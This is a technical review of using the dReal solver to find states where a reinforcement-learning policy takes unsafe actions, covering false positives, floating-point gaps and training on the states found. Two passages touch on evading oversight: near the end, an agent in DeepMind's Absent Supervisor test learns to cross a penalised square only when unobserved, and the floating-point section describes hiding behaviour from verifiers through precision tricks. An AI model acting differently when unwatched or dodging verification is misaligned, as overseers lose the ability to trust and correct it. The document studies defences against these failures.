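They call a procedure δ-complete if it always ends with a correct answer to the δ-decision problem. They prove that, for a list of equations that must all hold, some ε makes interval constraint propagation δ-complete for a given δ if and only if the pruning method meets all three conditions.

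The paper shows that each condition is necessary by constructing a method that lacks it and fails. Without W1, pruning could return the starting box every time, and the search would never end. Without W2, a method could prune the box [−1, 1] to the single point x = 1 for f(x) = x² + 1, which has no zero. This removes no solution, but the search then returns δ-sat with a point where f = 2. Without W3, a method could discard every box and report unsat for every formula.

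An unsat answer is reliable because, by W3, the solver never removes a solution, so if it has discarded every box, there was none. For δ-sat, the proof chooses ε small enough that f changes by less than δ across a box of size ε. By W2, the interval for f on the final box contains 0, and the proof concludes that f is within δ of 0 throughout the box.

That last step holds only if the intervals also tighten as the boxes shrink, because interval arithmetic overestimates, and the interval for f can contain 0 even when f stays well away from 0. Ordinary interval arithmetic does tighten this way for functions like tanh, but the paper's definition of an interval bound does not require it. A bound that always returned [−100, 100] would fit the definition, and the search would then accept x² + 1 = 0.

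*Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) uses a different stopping rule, which closes this gap. This version keeps splitting until the computed interval for every constraint is narrower than δ, whatever the size of the box. An interval that contains 0 and is narrower than δ cannot include any value further than δ from 0. With this rule, poor bounds slow the search or even keep it from ending, but they do not lead to a wrong δ-sat.

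### Queries that contain "or"

dReal handles "or" through the DPLL(T) design, with interval constraint propagation as the theory solver, a combination that Gao and colleagues call DPLL⟨ICP⟩. The answer is δ-sat as soon as the search finds a box for one of the sets of constraints that the SAT solver proposes, and unsat once every set has failed.

In Serrano and Warren's Lunar Lander query, the "or" separates states to the right of the pad from those to the left. The SAT solver can start with the right-hand case, which requires x > 0.25 and three comparisons between scores to hold. If dReal rules out every box in that case, the SAT solver moves to the left-hand one. dReal must search both cases completely to return unsat, but it can return δ-sat as soon as it succeeds in either.

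Gao and colleagues prove that the combination is δ-complete under the same three conditions. Their proof requires formulas without "not", so they first rewrite "not (x > 0.25)" as "x ≤ 0.25" and "f ≠ 0" as "f < 0 or f > 0".

### Why the cost grows so quickly

The solver must divide the region more finely when the policy comes closer to taking the specified action. With c = 1.6 in the two-action network, A's score is always at least 0.077 below the other action's, and plain evaluation and halving proves unsat after 15 boxes, the smallest 0.125 wide. With c = 1.53, the smallest gap is only 0.007, and the same method needs 51 boxes, with those nearest zero about 0.016 wide. A query therefore takes a lot of computation when the specified action is a close second over much of the region, even if the policy never takes it.

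These numbers multiply with each added input. Halving one input five times cuts its range into 32 pieces. Doing this for Lunar Lander's six continuous inputs produces 32⁶ = 2³⁰ boxes, slightly more than a billion. If evaluating the network on one box took 10 microseconds (an assumed figure), evaluating it on all of them would take three hours. Halving every input once more would multiply the number of boxes by 64 and increase the time to eight days. At the same speed, the five seconds that Serrano and Warren allowed per query would cover half a million boxes, enough to halve each input three times. Using 64 processors would allow only one more halving of every input in the same time.

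Larger networks also make the bounds looser. Each neuron in the second layer of the Lunar Lander policy computes a weighted sum of 32 outputs from the first layer. These outputs all depend on the same eight inputs, so their changes partly cancel, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. In an invented example where the 32 intervals are each 0.1 wide and the weights are all 0.5 or −0.5, the computed interval for the sum is 1.6 wide, however much the true changes cancel. The score comparison then combines 32 such neurons. The solver can tighten these bounds only by shrinking the box, and every extra layer can loosen them again.

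Encoding each neuron as a variable adds 64 sides to the box. In principle the solver only needs to split the sides for the state variables, because the state determines the values of all the neurons. The general algorithm, however, may split any side that is still too long, including those for neurons.

The solver has to examine a billion boxes if pruning fails everywhere. In practice, it may remove most of the region while the boxes are still large, or find a surviving box early. There is no way to predict from the theory how many boxes it will examine for a particular policy, so run times can only be estimated from measurements.

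### Options and output

The default tolerance is 0.001, and the user can change it with `--precision`. The `--polytope` option adds a pruning step that encloses the constraints in linear inequalities, and `--worklist-fixpoint` selects a different procedure for repeating the pruning steps until the box stops changing. `--jobs` sets the number of parallel jobs. The README lists no option for limiting the total running time, so a user who wants to limit each query to five seconds has to stop the program from outside.

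On the command line, `--model` asks for the same intervals that the Python function returns. For the README's example, sin(x) + cos(y) = z, they are, after rounding:

```
x : [1.24723, 1.24758]
y : [8.92906, 8.92976]
z : [0.06815, 0.06859]
```

At the midpoints, sin(x) + cos(y) and z are both about 0.0684. A policy needs a single state as input, so testing such an answer with a forward pass requires choosing a point from the box, such as its midpoint.

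### Proofs for unsat answers

A user can check a δ-sat answer by putting the values it returns into the formula. An unsat answer comes with no values to check, so the user has to trust the solver's arithmetic, which can be wrong. While building dReal, Gao and colleagues found that the standard C library in Ubuntu 12.10 had serious errors in its exponential and trigonometric functions. When set to round upwards, it computed sin(−2.437592) as more than 10⁵³. An interval solver using this library could discard a box that contained a solution.

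Their remedy is to turn the search into a proof that a separate program can check. The proof is a tree whose root is the claim that no point in the starting box satisfies the constraints. Each split or pruning step divides a claim into claims about smaller boxes, and the leaves are simple enough to check directly. In the two-action example, one leaf would be the claim that f is negative on all of [0.5, 1]. The checker confirms this by recomputing the interval [−0.595, −0.074]. It also confirms that the smaller boxes cover the larger one, regardless of why the solver chose them.

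If the solver discarded a box using a method stronger than the checker's simple interval arithmetic, the checker divides the box and runs the solver again to get a more detailed proof for each part. This can take a long time and may never finish.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 916 formulas from Flyspeck, a project to verify a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Most had only around ten variables but very many non-linear operations. With δ = 0.001 and five minutes for each formula, dReal returned unsat for 107. The checker confirmed 72 of those answers but could not confirm the other 35, because their proofs were too large or required too many subdivisions. Checking can take far longer than solving. One formula with six variables took 1.7 seconds to solve and 204 seconds to check, and its proof had more than two million lines.

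The dReal project website documents a `--proof` option that writes such a proof, and a script that checks it, but these instructions are for an older version of dReal. The dReal 4 README doesn't list `--proof`, so someone who wants a checked unsat answer may have to run the older version or confirm the result with another tool.

### The state of the software in 2026

Development of dReal appears to have stopped in 2024, though the code is still public under the Apache 2.0 licence. The current release, 4.21.06.2, is from June 2021. RepositoryStats' *dreal / dreal4* reported 1,361 commits in March 2025, when the last commit was about a year old and there were 46 open issues. The commit count was the same in May 2026.

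dReal's README gives installation instructions for Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04 and for macOS 11 to 13. PyPI, the Python package index, has ready-built files for Python 3.6 to 3.11 on Linux but only up to 3.9 on macOS. The maintainers added the Linux files for 3.10 and 3.11 after the original release, so PyPI shows its standard warning about late additions. Users of the ready-built files still need to install IBEX, the interval library dReal depends on, and CLP, a linear programming solver. For users with a newer version of Python, the practical choices are to keep an older one for dReal, build dReal from source, or use the project's Docker image, which contains dReal 4 on Ubuntu 18.04.

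## What do the answers prove, and how are false positives caught?

An unsat answer proves that no state in the region makes the policy take the specified action, as long as the network runs in exact arithmetic. With a δ-sat answer, dReal returns a box of states that at least come close to satisfying the query, and the user has to check whether any of them satisfies it exactly. If dReal times out, the user doesn't learn whether such a state exists.

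### What each answer establishes

Let an action's lead be its score minus the highest score of any other action. Ignoring how the software breaks ties, the policy takes an action wherever its lead is zero or more. Let L be action A's largest lead in the region. Suppose the query writes each score as one nested expression and the region is a box. By the definitions of Gao and colleagues, only δ-sat is then correct if L ≥ 0, only unsat is correct if L < −δ, and either is correct in between. So unsat proves that L is negative, while δ-sat proves only that L is at least −δ.

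Gao and colleagues also describe the weakened formula in terms of perturbations. It has a solution exactly when the original formula would have one after adding some constant, no larger than δ, to each of its equations. For a policy, δ-sat therefore means that either this policy or one with very slightly different scores takes A somewhere. They argue that a system can hardly count as safe if such a small change would make it unsafe. This is a fair point about a policy still in training, because the next update may well move its scores by more than 0.001. But δ-sat doesn't prove that the present policy takes A.

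A timeout means that the solver neither found a state nor ruled one out within the limit. Searches slow down near ties, but a timeout is not reliable evidence of one. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes functions meant to prove that a control system is stable or safe, and solvers check each condition the function must meet. One condition contained a cosine and covered the whole plane, so dReal could not check it without bounds. Another solver, cvc5, reached its 30-second limit. A proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then established that the quantity in question was at least 0.3, when it only had to be positive.

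If the region is divided into boxes in advance, the unsat answers for the finished boxes remain valid after a timeout, and only the unfinished boxes need more time.

### A false positive on the two-action network

In the two-action network, A's score peaks at x = 0, where it is 1.52319. With c = 1.5236, A scores about 0.00041 less than B even there, so the policy takes B in every state.

With δ = 0.001, dReal accepts any state where A scores at least 1.5226, which includes every x within about 0.03 of zero. It may return x = 0.02, for example, where A scores 1.5229 and the policy takes B. It may also return unsat, because L lies between −δ and 0. With δ = 0.0001, A would have to score at least 1.5235. No state reaches that score, so dReal must return unsat.

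A δ-sat answer from dReal doesn't establish whether a condition holds or fails, so Cao and colleagues' system passes the problem to Lean, as it does after a timeout. They report proofs for 81 of 105 benchmark problems, including 22 that the SMT solvers alone left unresolved. Lean checks a proof of the exact statement, without a numerical tolerance, but a person or, in their system, a language model has to find that proof.

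### Checking the returned state

False positives can be caught by running a forward pass on a state from the returned box to see whether the policy takes the specified actions, which takes very little compute. Serrano and Warren don't count a state as an answer if it fails this check. The check should use the same program and numerical precision that will control the agent, so that the result applies to the policy in use.

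A state that passes proves that the policy takes A for at least one input, but if a state fails, the policy may still take A at another. Suppose c = 1.5, so that the policy takes A up to x = 0.1907, and dReal returns the box [0.1904, 0.1912]. The policy takes B at the midpoint, 0.1908, but takes A at the left end.

Even if no state in the returned box is a genuine solution, there may be solutions elsewhere. With the same c and δ = 0.001, the box [0.192, 0.193] is a correct δ-sat answer because A trails B by less than 0.001 throughout, although the policy takes B at every state in it. dReal stops at the first small box it cannot rule out, so it may have returned this one without examining the states near zero, where the policy takes A.

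The sensible next step is to search near the box that dReal returns. Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, sample states from this box and note that some may only come close to violating the condition. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, sample around the box, evaluate the condition at each sample, and keep only the samples that violate it.

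In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) train networks to separate a system's safe states from its unsafe ones, and use the solver dReal or Z3 to look for states where the network fails. Around each state the solver returns, they generate random points and use gradients to move each point in the direction that makes the failure worse. This is very fast because the software that trains a network already computes gradients.

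For a policy, the search tries to increase A's lead. Starting from x = 0.1925 in the box above, the lead grows by about 0.24 for each unit that x decreases. A step of 0.01 reaches 0.1825, where A scores 1.502 and wins. With c = 1.5236, the same search ends at x = 0 with A still 0.00041 behind. That result is convincing here because the score has only one peak. With eight inputs, the search could stop at a low peak when a higher one exists elsewhere, so a failed search is not a proof and the user needs another query.

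Some solvers use a failed candidate to tighten their constraints. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes one for ReLU networks that starts with looser linear constraints in place of the exact ReLU rule for some neurons. When a candidate fails the forward pass, the solver finds a neuron whose value in the candidate differs from the value ReLU would give. It then imposes the exact rule on that neuron, which rules out the candidate. In dReal, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the query with a smaller δ.

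Peruffo and colleagues add false positives to the training data, where an extra sample does no harm and may make the next network more robust. Their guarantee relies only on unsat answers. A false positive is more serious in a list of a policy's mistakes, because the list then includes an action the policy does not take.

### Lowering δ

A smaller δ narrows the range of leads that can produce a false positive, but never eliminates it. At δ = 0.0001, dReal handles c = 1.5236 correctly but may still return a false positive if c is between 1.52319 and 1.52328.

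A smaller δ can also require dReal to finish a longer proof. Proving unsat by evaluating and halving boxes took 51 boxes with c = 1.53, but takes 215 with c = 1.5236, the smallest about 0.001 wide. At δ = 0.0001, dReal must complete a proof of this kind, but at δ = 0.001 the definitions also allow it to stop with δ-sat.

With six continuous inputs, making the boxes ten times narrower along every input multiplies their number by about a million wherever A is too close to a tie for the solver to prune them.

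dReal can be fast on small problems even with a very small δ. Peruffo and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁶, a thousandth of the default, for four systems with two or three state variables, and dReal's checks took at most 0.04 seconds in total for each system. Two of the four networks had one hidden layer of ten neurons with polynomial activations, and none had more than three inputs, so these times are weak evidence of how long dReal would take on a tanh policy with 64 neurons and eight inputs.

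If a condition is exactly at its limit somewhere in the region, no δ is small enough to rule out a false positive. Hu and colleagues need a function to be positive everywhere except at the origin, where it is zero. Near the origin the solver's intervals always contain zero, so Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around it and use a separate proof for the states inside. The two-action network would have the same problem if c exactly equalled A's peak score and the query were for states where A scores strictly more than B. No such state exists, but dReal could return a false positive at every δ.

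### Requiring a margin

Another remedy is to ask for more than the policy needs. If the query requires A to lead by at least δ, relaxing it by δ brings the requirement back to zero. A δ-sat answer then proves that the policy really does take A. For scores written as nested expressions, the correct answers are:

| Largest lead of A in the region | Query with no margin | Query with margin δ |
|---|---|---|
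| δ or more | δ-sat | δ-sat |
| 0 or more, but less than δ | δ-sat | either |
| −δ or more, but less than 0 | either | unsat |
| less than −δ | unsat | unsat |

An unsat answer to the query without a margin proves that the policy never takes A, and a δ-sat answer to the query with a margin proves that it sometimes does. If the query without a margin returns δ-sat and the one with a margin returns unsat, A's largest lead is within δ of zero.

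A margin of δ is too small if the formula has a variable for each hidden neuron, because dReal relaxes the neurons' equations too. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which A's lead over another action is a constant plus the weighted sum

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where the h's are the outputs of the hidden neurons. The relaxed formula lets each h differ from its true tanh value by up to δ, so the sum can differ from its true value by up to δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). It also lets the lead fall short of the required margin m by δ. The true lead is therefore at least

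m − δ(1 + |w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

and a δ-sat answer is certain to be genuine if m is at least δ(1 + |w₁| + … + |wₙ|). In the two-action network the weights are 1 and −1, so the margin has to be 3δ.

The same calculation explains why the two ways of writing the query can give different answers. With c = 1.5236 again, no margin and δ = 0.0002, the nested form requires A to score at least 1.5234. That is impossible, so dReal must return unsat. With named neurons, it may return x = 0, h₁ = 0.76175 and h₂ = −0.76175. Each h is about 0.00016 further from zero than the true tanh value, which is within the tolerance, and their difference of 1.5235 is enough to pass the relaxed comparison. The two neuron tolerances and the comparison tolerance add up, so A's true score only has to reach c − 3δ = 1.5230, which it does for every x within about 0.017 of zero.

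With a second hidden layer, the first-layer errors pass through another set of weights. Tanh never magnifies an error, since its slope is at most 1, but the weighted sums can. Suppose that each layer has 32 neurons, as in the Lunar Lander policy, and that every weight after the first layer, including those in the comparison of two scores, is 0.5 or −0.5 (invented values). Each first-layer output can be off by δ, each second-layer output by 16δ + δ = 17δ, and the comparison by 16 × 17δ + δ = 273δ. At the default tolerance, the margin has to be 0.273. If the formula also has a separate variable for every neuron's weighted sum, the margin rises to 545δ. A guarantee has to cover these worst cases, in which all the errors push in the same direction.

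A margin may cause the solver to miss states where A leads only narrowly. With c = 1.522, the policy takes A for every x within 0.043 of zero, but A's lead never exceeds 0.0012. A nested query with a margin of 0.001 must find such a state. A query with named neurons needs a margin of 0.003, so it may return unsat even though the policy does take A. In Lunar Lander, a margin of 0.273 is small compared with Q-values in the tens, but the solver may still miss a state where the wrong engine's Q-value is highest by only 0.1, so the policy fires it.

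A margin can also go into the policy. Before dReal checks the original conditions, Verdier and Mazo test their candidate controllers at sampled states against conditions tightened by some ε of at least δ. If a candidate meets the tighter conditions everywhere, dReal must return unsat. A policy could similarly be trained until the unwanted action's score trails the highest score by more than δ throughout the region. Testing samples cannot guarantee this margin between them, so dReal may still return δ-sat. Hu and colleagues use a margin in the same way, and warn that one below the solver's tolerance may make the check very slow.

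### States just outside the region

The tolerance can affect the region as well as the action. dReal applies simple bounds such as x ≤ 1 directly to its starting box, but it relaxes more complicated conditions. For example, "faster than 0.5", written as vₓ² + v_y² > 0.25, is relaxed to vₓ² + v_y² ≥ 0.249. A state with a speed of 0.4995 would then qualify despite being too slow, and a forward pass might confirm that the policy takes A there. The check on a returned state should therefore test every condition in the query. Alternatively, the query can require vₓ² + v_y² ≥ 0.251.

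Solvers without a δ can make similar errors. Julian and Kochenderfer used both Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, and ReluVal to search their Mountain Car cells for possible actions. Both tools search every cell completely, but Reluplex found three more cell-action pairs. In those cases, it returned a state just outside the cell. Reluplex has its own tolerance for the edges of a region, and the three pairs disappeared when Julian and Kochenderfer reduced it.

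These errors would not have undermined Julian and Kochenderfer's main result. To prove that the car always reaches the top of the hill, they assumed that the policy might take any of the actions found for a cell. An extra action makes the proof harder but doesn't invalidate it, whereas a missing action could.

### Getting several different states

A query returns one box, but studying or correcting a fault usually requires many states. Peruffo and colleagues describe the obvious method of adding the condition x ≠ x̄, where x̄ is the state already found, and running the solver again. They avoid it because each new state needs another run.

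With dReal, this method also fails for a more basic reason. Gao and colleagues rewrite x ≠ x̄ as "x < x̄ or x > x̄". After relaxation, this becomes "x ≤ x̄ + δ or x ≥ x̄ − δ", which is true of every number, including x̄, so the solver can keep returning the same state. An exact solver would have to return a different state, but that state might differ only in the twelfth decimal place.

The new condition must exclude a neighbourhood clearly larger than δ. In the two-action network with c = 1.5, if the first state is x = 0.1, the next query can require x ≤ 0.05 or x ≥ 0.15, and later queries can exclude the same distance around every state found so far. The policy takes A on an interval about 0.38 wide, so this produces at most eight states before dReal returns unsat. The unsat result proves that every state where the policy takes A lies within 0.05 of one already found.

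Excluding earlier states takes more computation in higher dimensions. With six continuous variables, "at least 0.05 away in some variable" is an "or" of twelve inequalities. Ten earlier states give 12¹⁰ combinations, about 62 billion, although the SAT solver can reject most of them in groups. A single distance also makes little sense when one variable is an angle and another a velocity, unless the query first puts them on a common scale.

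Serrano and Warren avoid these growing formulas by dividing the region into boxes and querying each one. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel, and a timeout in one does not delay the others. Queries on neighbouring boxes may still return almost the same state on either side of the shared edge. Leaving a small gap between the boxes would prevent that, but states in the gap would go unchecked. The random cloud used by Peruffo and colleagues produces extra states with the least computation, but they all lie near a single solution, so they reveal little about faults elsewhere.

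### Unsat and the deployed network

An unsat answer from dReal applies to the network as a function of real numbers. A deployed network normally uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and rounds the result of each operation. dReal allows for rounding in its own calculations, but the query does not model rounding in the policy.

For most states, rounding makes no difference. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, each operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The numbers in the two-action network are all small, so the computed lead should be within about 10⁻⁶ of the exact one. With c = 1.5236, A falls short by at least 0.00041, hundreds of times that error. With c = 1.5231884, A falls short by less than 10⁻⁷, smaller than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near c. The exact policy never takes A, but the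 deployed one might, depending on how its software rounds tanh.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that one can deliberately find images for which a verifier's proof is wrong in practice. They trained image classifiers on two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, and used MIPVerify, a tool that either proves that no small change to an image alters its predicted class or finds a change that does.

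The search first darkens an image almost to the point where MIPVerify stops reporting its class as safe, adjusting the brightness to within 10⁻⁷. Next, it uses MIPVerify to find the nearby image in which the correct class has the smallest lead. Finally, it makes random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that image's pixels until rounding error changes the network's classification. The search found such images for each of five ways of running the network in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. Each needed a separate search because the five make different rounding errors.

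Part of this failure is specific to MIPVerify. It relies on an optimisation program that works in floating point and does not bound its own errors, so some of MIPVerify's claims may be false even in exact arithmetic. dReal's outward rounding is meant to prevent that kind of error, but it does not account for differences between the exact network and the deployed one.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) study this second gap in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They prove that a verifier can bound the exact output correctly and still fail to bound the output of the deployed network. Verifying in exact arithmetic therefore solves the problem only if the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic. One cause of the gap is that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the terms, which parallel hardware may change from run to run. Another is that the result depends on the precision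 used. In their example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision.

An attacker can use such a sum to hide behaviour from a verifier. Suppose B's score is 1 and the attacker subtracts (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) from A's score. In exact arithmetic, A's score falls by 1 and never exceeds 0.523, so dReal correctly returns unsat. In single precision, A's score doesn't change, and the policy takes A for every x within 0.96 of zero. Szász and colleagues built networks whose outputs depend on the precision or the order of operations in this way, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

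If a policy's owner trained it without such tricks, a margin in the opposite direction can extend the proof to the deployed version. Let E be the most that rounding can change A's lead anywhere in the region. The query should then test whether A's lead is ever −E or more. If dReal returns unsat, the exact lead is always below −E, so the computed lead is always negative. Standard error analysis bounds the rounding error of a sum of n terms, added in any order. The bound is roughly n − 1 times the relative error of one operation, times the sum of the terms' absolute values. E must also include the errors carried forward from earlier layers and the errors of the tanh routine.

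Such a bound would also reveal the problem with the hidden sum above. The absolute values of its three terms add up to about 2²⁵, so the bound is about 4, and with E that large the query can no longer return unsat.

Running the policy in double precision is a simpler precaution. It reduces the error of each operation by a factor of about 500 million and adds little computation for a network as small as the Lunar Lander policy. Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating point by using quantised networks, which use a small set of fixed values. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions that fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, can also make such proofs hold in practice. Other papers verify the floating-point network itself, including *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point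 Execution* (2026).

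## What happens when the states found are used for training?

When a solver finds a state in which the policy takes a bad action, that state can be added to the agent's training data with a penalty. This is the main idea of Introspection Learning, the algorithm that Serrano and Warren built around the introspection oracle. In Lunar Lander, their agents solved the task in a mean of 893 episodes, while ordinary agents on average did not solve it in the steps allowed. Serrano and Warren did not test whether bad states from a solver help more than those from a search that needs less computation.

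### The algorithm

Introspection Learning needs an off-policy learning algorithm, which means one that can learn from any record of an action and its result, whatever chose the action. Double DQN is off-policy. It stores past steps of play in a replay buffer, and each entry holds a state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended there. Serrano and Warren used a buffer of 100,000 entries and trained the network on a batch of 64 after every second step of play. Since the entries don't have to come from the current policy's own play, a programmer can add steps that never happened:

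```
start with random weights and an empty replay buffer
for each episode:
    train the agent as usual
    if the episode is on the schedule and the average reward is below R:
        for each query:
            ask the solver for a state
            if it returns a genuine one:
                add the state and the policy's action to the buffer
                as the last step of an episode, with reward −100
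```

In Lunar Lander, the queries ran every 100 episodes and stopped permanently once the average reward over 100 episodes passed the cutoff R. A run of 893 episodes therefore has at most eight rounds of queries.

For an ordinary entry, Double DQN moves the action's Q-value towards the reward plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state. The last step of an episode has no next state, so its target is the reward alone, here −100. Suppose firing the main engine would push the craft away from the pad, but it has a Q-value of 31 and the next best action has 15 (invented figures). Training pulls the 31 towards −100, and the policy changes its action as soon as the value drops below 15. The same weights produce the Q-values in nearby states, so one entry can correct a whole region, but it can also lower Q-values that were right.

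The entry makes the state-action pair terminal, but not the state itself. Serrano and Warren point out that this differs from the usual definition, in which an episode ends when the agent reaches a certain state. In the example, the other three actions keep their Q-values, so the state's value is still 15 and the agent has no reason to avoid it.

Serrano and Warren also used prioritised experience replay, which draws entries with large errors more often. With their settings, an entry whose Q-value is off by 131 is about 19 times as likely to enter a batch as one that is off by 1. To correct for this bias, the method weights each update from the first entry about one-sixth as heavily as an update from the second.

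False positives would harm training, because the algorithm stores each state with whatever action the policy takes in it. If dReal returned a state where the policy acts sensibly, and nobody ran the forward pass to check, training on the buffer would penalise the sensible action.

Serrano and Warren mention a variant that changes the task less, in which the programmer puts the simulator into the state the solver found, carries out the action, and stores the true reward and next state. They chose the fixed penalty because they were considering applications where gathering experience is risky or expensive.

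### Does the penalty change the best policy?

An agent that receives invented penalties might learn to do something other than the original task. Serrano and Warren prove that under two assumptions the best policies stay the same. Let M be the original task and B a set of state-action pairs. The assumptions are:

- Bad set: a policy counts as good exactly when it never takes action a in state s for any pair (s, a) in B.
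- Strong compatibility: every optimal policy for M is good.

The first assumption holds for any rule about single actions, but not for a rule such as "don't fire the main engine more than 20 times", because no single firing breaks that rule by itself.

Let Q_M^π(s, a) be the expected total discounted reward in M if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. The changed task M† ends whenever the agent takes a pair in B, and pays the reward

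r†(s, a) = −1 + min_π Q_M^π(s, a),

which is one point less than the worst expected total any policy could have after that action. All other rewards stay as they were. The theorem states that M and M† have exactly the same optimal policies, where "optimal" means best from every state.

1. A good policy never takes a pair in B, so it collects the same rewards in both tasks and has the same value in every state.
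2. Let π* be optimal for M. By strong compatibility it is good, so it keeps its value in M†. Changing its action for one step does not help there. An action outside B is worth what it was worth in M, and an action in B is worth at least one point less than in M. A policy that no such change can improve is optimal, so π* is optimal for M†.
3. Suppose some policy takes a bad action a in state s. In M† it then collects r†(s, a), which is less than π* collects from s. That policy is not optimal for M†, so every optimal policy for M† is good.
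4. An optimal policy for M† has the same value as π* in M†. Both are good, so by step 1 they also have the same value in M, and the policy is optimal for M.

Steps 2 and 3 of the proof hold for any penalty lower than the value of π* in the state concerned, so the formula for r† is stricter than necessary.

### Do the assumptions hold in Lunar Lander?

The penalty of −100 is Lunar Lander's own reward for a crash, not a value from the theorem. The formula gives a different number for each pair, which may be above or below −100. A policy that spins away from the pad before it crashes also loses points for distance, speed and tilt, which lowers the value. Discounting raises it, since a crash that comes 100 steps later counts as about −37.

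Under the weaker condition, −100 is low enough wherever the best policy's expected total is above −100, which should cover most states in which the craft can be saved. The exceptions are states in which a crash is already unavoidable. If the best possible total in such a state is −120, ending the episode at −100 gives a higher total, so the changed task rewards the bad action.

The second assumption, strong compatibility, is the more serious problem. The queries treat any action that pushes the craft away from the pad as bad when |x| exceeds 0.25, even if the craft is braking on a fast approach. If the best policy brakes in such a state, the assumption is false and the theorem does not apply.

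A weaker result still holds. The best good policy is optimal for the changed task as long as the penalty is lower than that policy's expected return from each state. The argument is the same as step 2, with the best good policy in place of π*. For Lunar Lander, this is the best policy that never pushes away from the pad while outside the central strip. Such a policy has to approach slowly or brake only within 0.25 of the centre. It may score less than the true optimum, but perhaps still more than the 200 points that count as solving the task.

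The agents didn't train on exactly this changed task either, because the algorithm adds the penalty only to states that the solver supplies. When the craft brakes during actual play, the buffer records the true reward and next state. Suppose braking really leads to a total of 180 and not braking to 150 (invented figures again). If one in twenty of the entries near that state comes from the solver, and training draws them evenly, the network's estimate for braking settles near the average, 166, and the agent still brakes. If one in five does, the average is 124 and the agent stops braking. So whether a mistaken query does damage depends on the ratio of solver states to ordinary experience, which the theorem does not cover.

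This may be one reason Serrano and Warren found the states useful mainly early in training. The policy is poor then, so a bias towards the pad mostly improves it. Later, the same bias can make the policy worse if it has learned when to brake.

### The Lunar Lander experiment

Serrano and Warren trained agents with and without introspection on 20 random seeds, for at most 500,000 steps per run. The agents with introspection solved the task after 893 episodes on average. Serrano and Warren write only that the baseline failed to solve the task "on average" within the limit, so some baseline runs may have succeeded. They don't report how many did, if any, or the spread around the 893-episode average.

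The method also appears in US patent 11669731, granted on 6 June 2023. Its description, *Solving based introspection to augment the training of reinforcement learning agents* (2023), reports two more Lunar Lander comparisons. In the first, the solver ran only once, on the initial network with random weights. The agent found a solution in about 2,900 episodes and 45 minutes, while the baseline took around two hours. The solver added five to ten minutes at the start, but even if the 45 minutes exclude this, the agent took less than half the baseline's time. In the second, the solver ran periodically, and the agent converged twice as fast as its baseline. The two experiments used different baseline agents, and the description does not give the number of runs for either result.

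The single round of queries is the more informative of the two. A network with random weights has not learned anything, so its bad states reveal no particular fault. The agent gained the rule in the queries, that pushing away from the pad is bad, which the baseline had to learn from rewards. A program could supply that rule with much less computation by drawing random states with x above 0.25, running a forward pass on each, and keeping those where the policy pushes right. Early in training, it should usually find plenty. Because Double DQN is off-policy, the program could also skip the network, pair the random states with the bad action and store them at −100. Neither the paper nor the patent compares the solver with a control of this kind, so the speed-up may come largely or entirely from the rule.

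*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a related problem. It trains a network to certify which states are safe, and corrects it with states where the certificate fails. One version finds these states by enumerating the unsafe regions, and the other draws states at random and keeps the failures. On a pendulum task, enumeration took 1,563 ± 111 iterations to reach a verified certificate, and random sampling took 1,934 ± 506. Enumeration needed about 19% fewer iterations and was much more consistent, but this gain is modest, and far smaller than the gap between Serrano and Warren's agents and their baseline.

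The patent's broadest claims cover a mobile platform with sensors, such as a robot or a vehicle, whose network trains partly on states from an SMT solver that runs on a schedule. They mention neither dReal nor a penalty of −100. If all the states found for a car show it leaving the road on the left, the patent's description recommends adding mirrored copies in which it leaves on the right. It also warns that the added states can make training unstable when the policy is close to converging.

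### Two tasks that needed no solver

The other two experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. The bad actions there are moves from a few known squares, so a program can check them all with forward passes. Serrano and Warren did this at every time step and added the bad moves to training as terminal steps with a reward of −100. These experiments test the training method but not dReal.

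In Cliff Walk, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a row of cliff squares along the bottom edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and ends the episode. Serrano and Warren trained five agents with introspection and five without, until the average reward reached −30. At each step they counted the squares from which the policy would walk into the cliff, and they summed these counts over training. The average total was 112 with introspection and 29,501 without.

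The ratio of more than 260 to 1 needs careful reading because the totals count squares from which the policy would step off, not actual falls. A policy with five such squares adds five at every time step until it changes, even if the agent never visits them. These are also the errors that the method corrects at each step. The corrections do work almost at once and persist, since agents with introspection rarely had such a policy after the first episode. The benefit for the task itself was small. Agents with introspection solved it in 208 episodes and those without in 229, a 9% difference that could be chance with five seeds.

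Cliff Walk trivially satisfies the theorem's assumptions because a step into the cliff already ends the episode with a reward of −100. The extra entries therefore leave the task unchanged, and the agent learns about each fall without experiencing it.

Absent Supervisor, one of DeepMind's safety tests, is the opposite case. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. The short route crosses an orange square, where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present. A supervisor is present in half the episodes. The designers want the agent always to avoid the square, but it scores higher by crossing when the supervisor is absent. Ordinary Double DQN learned to cross the square, while the final policy trained with introspection went round it.

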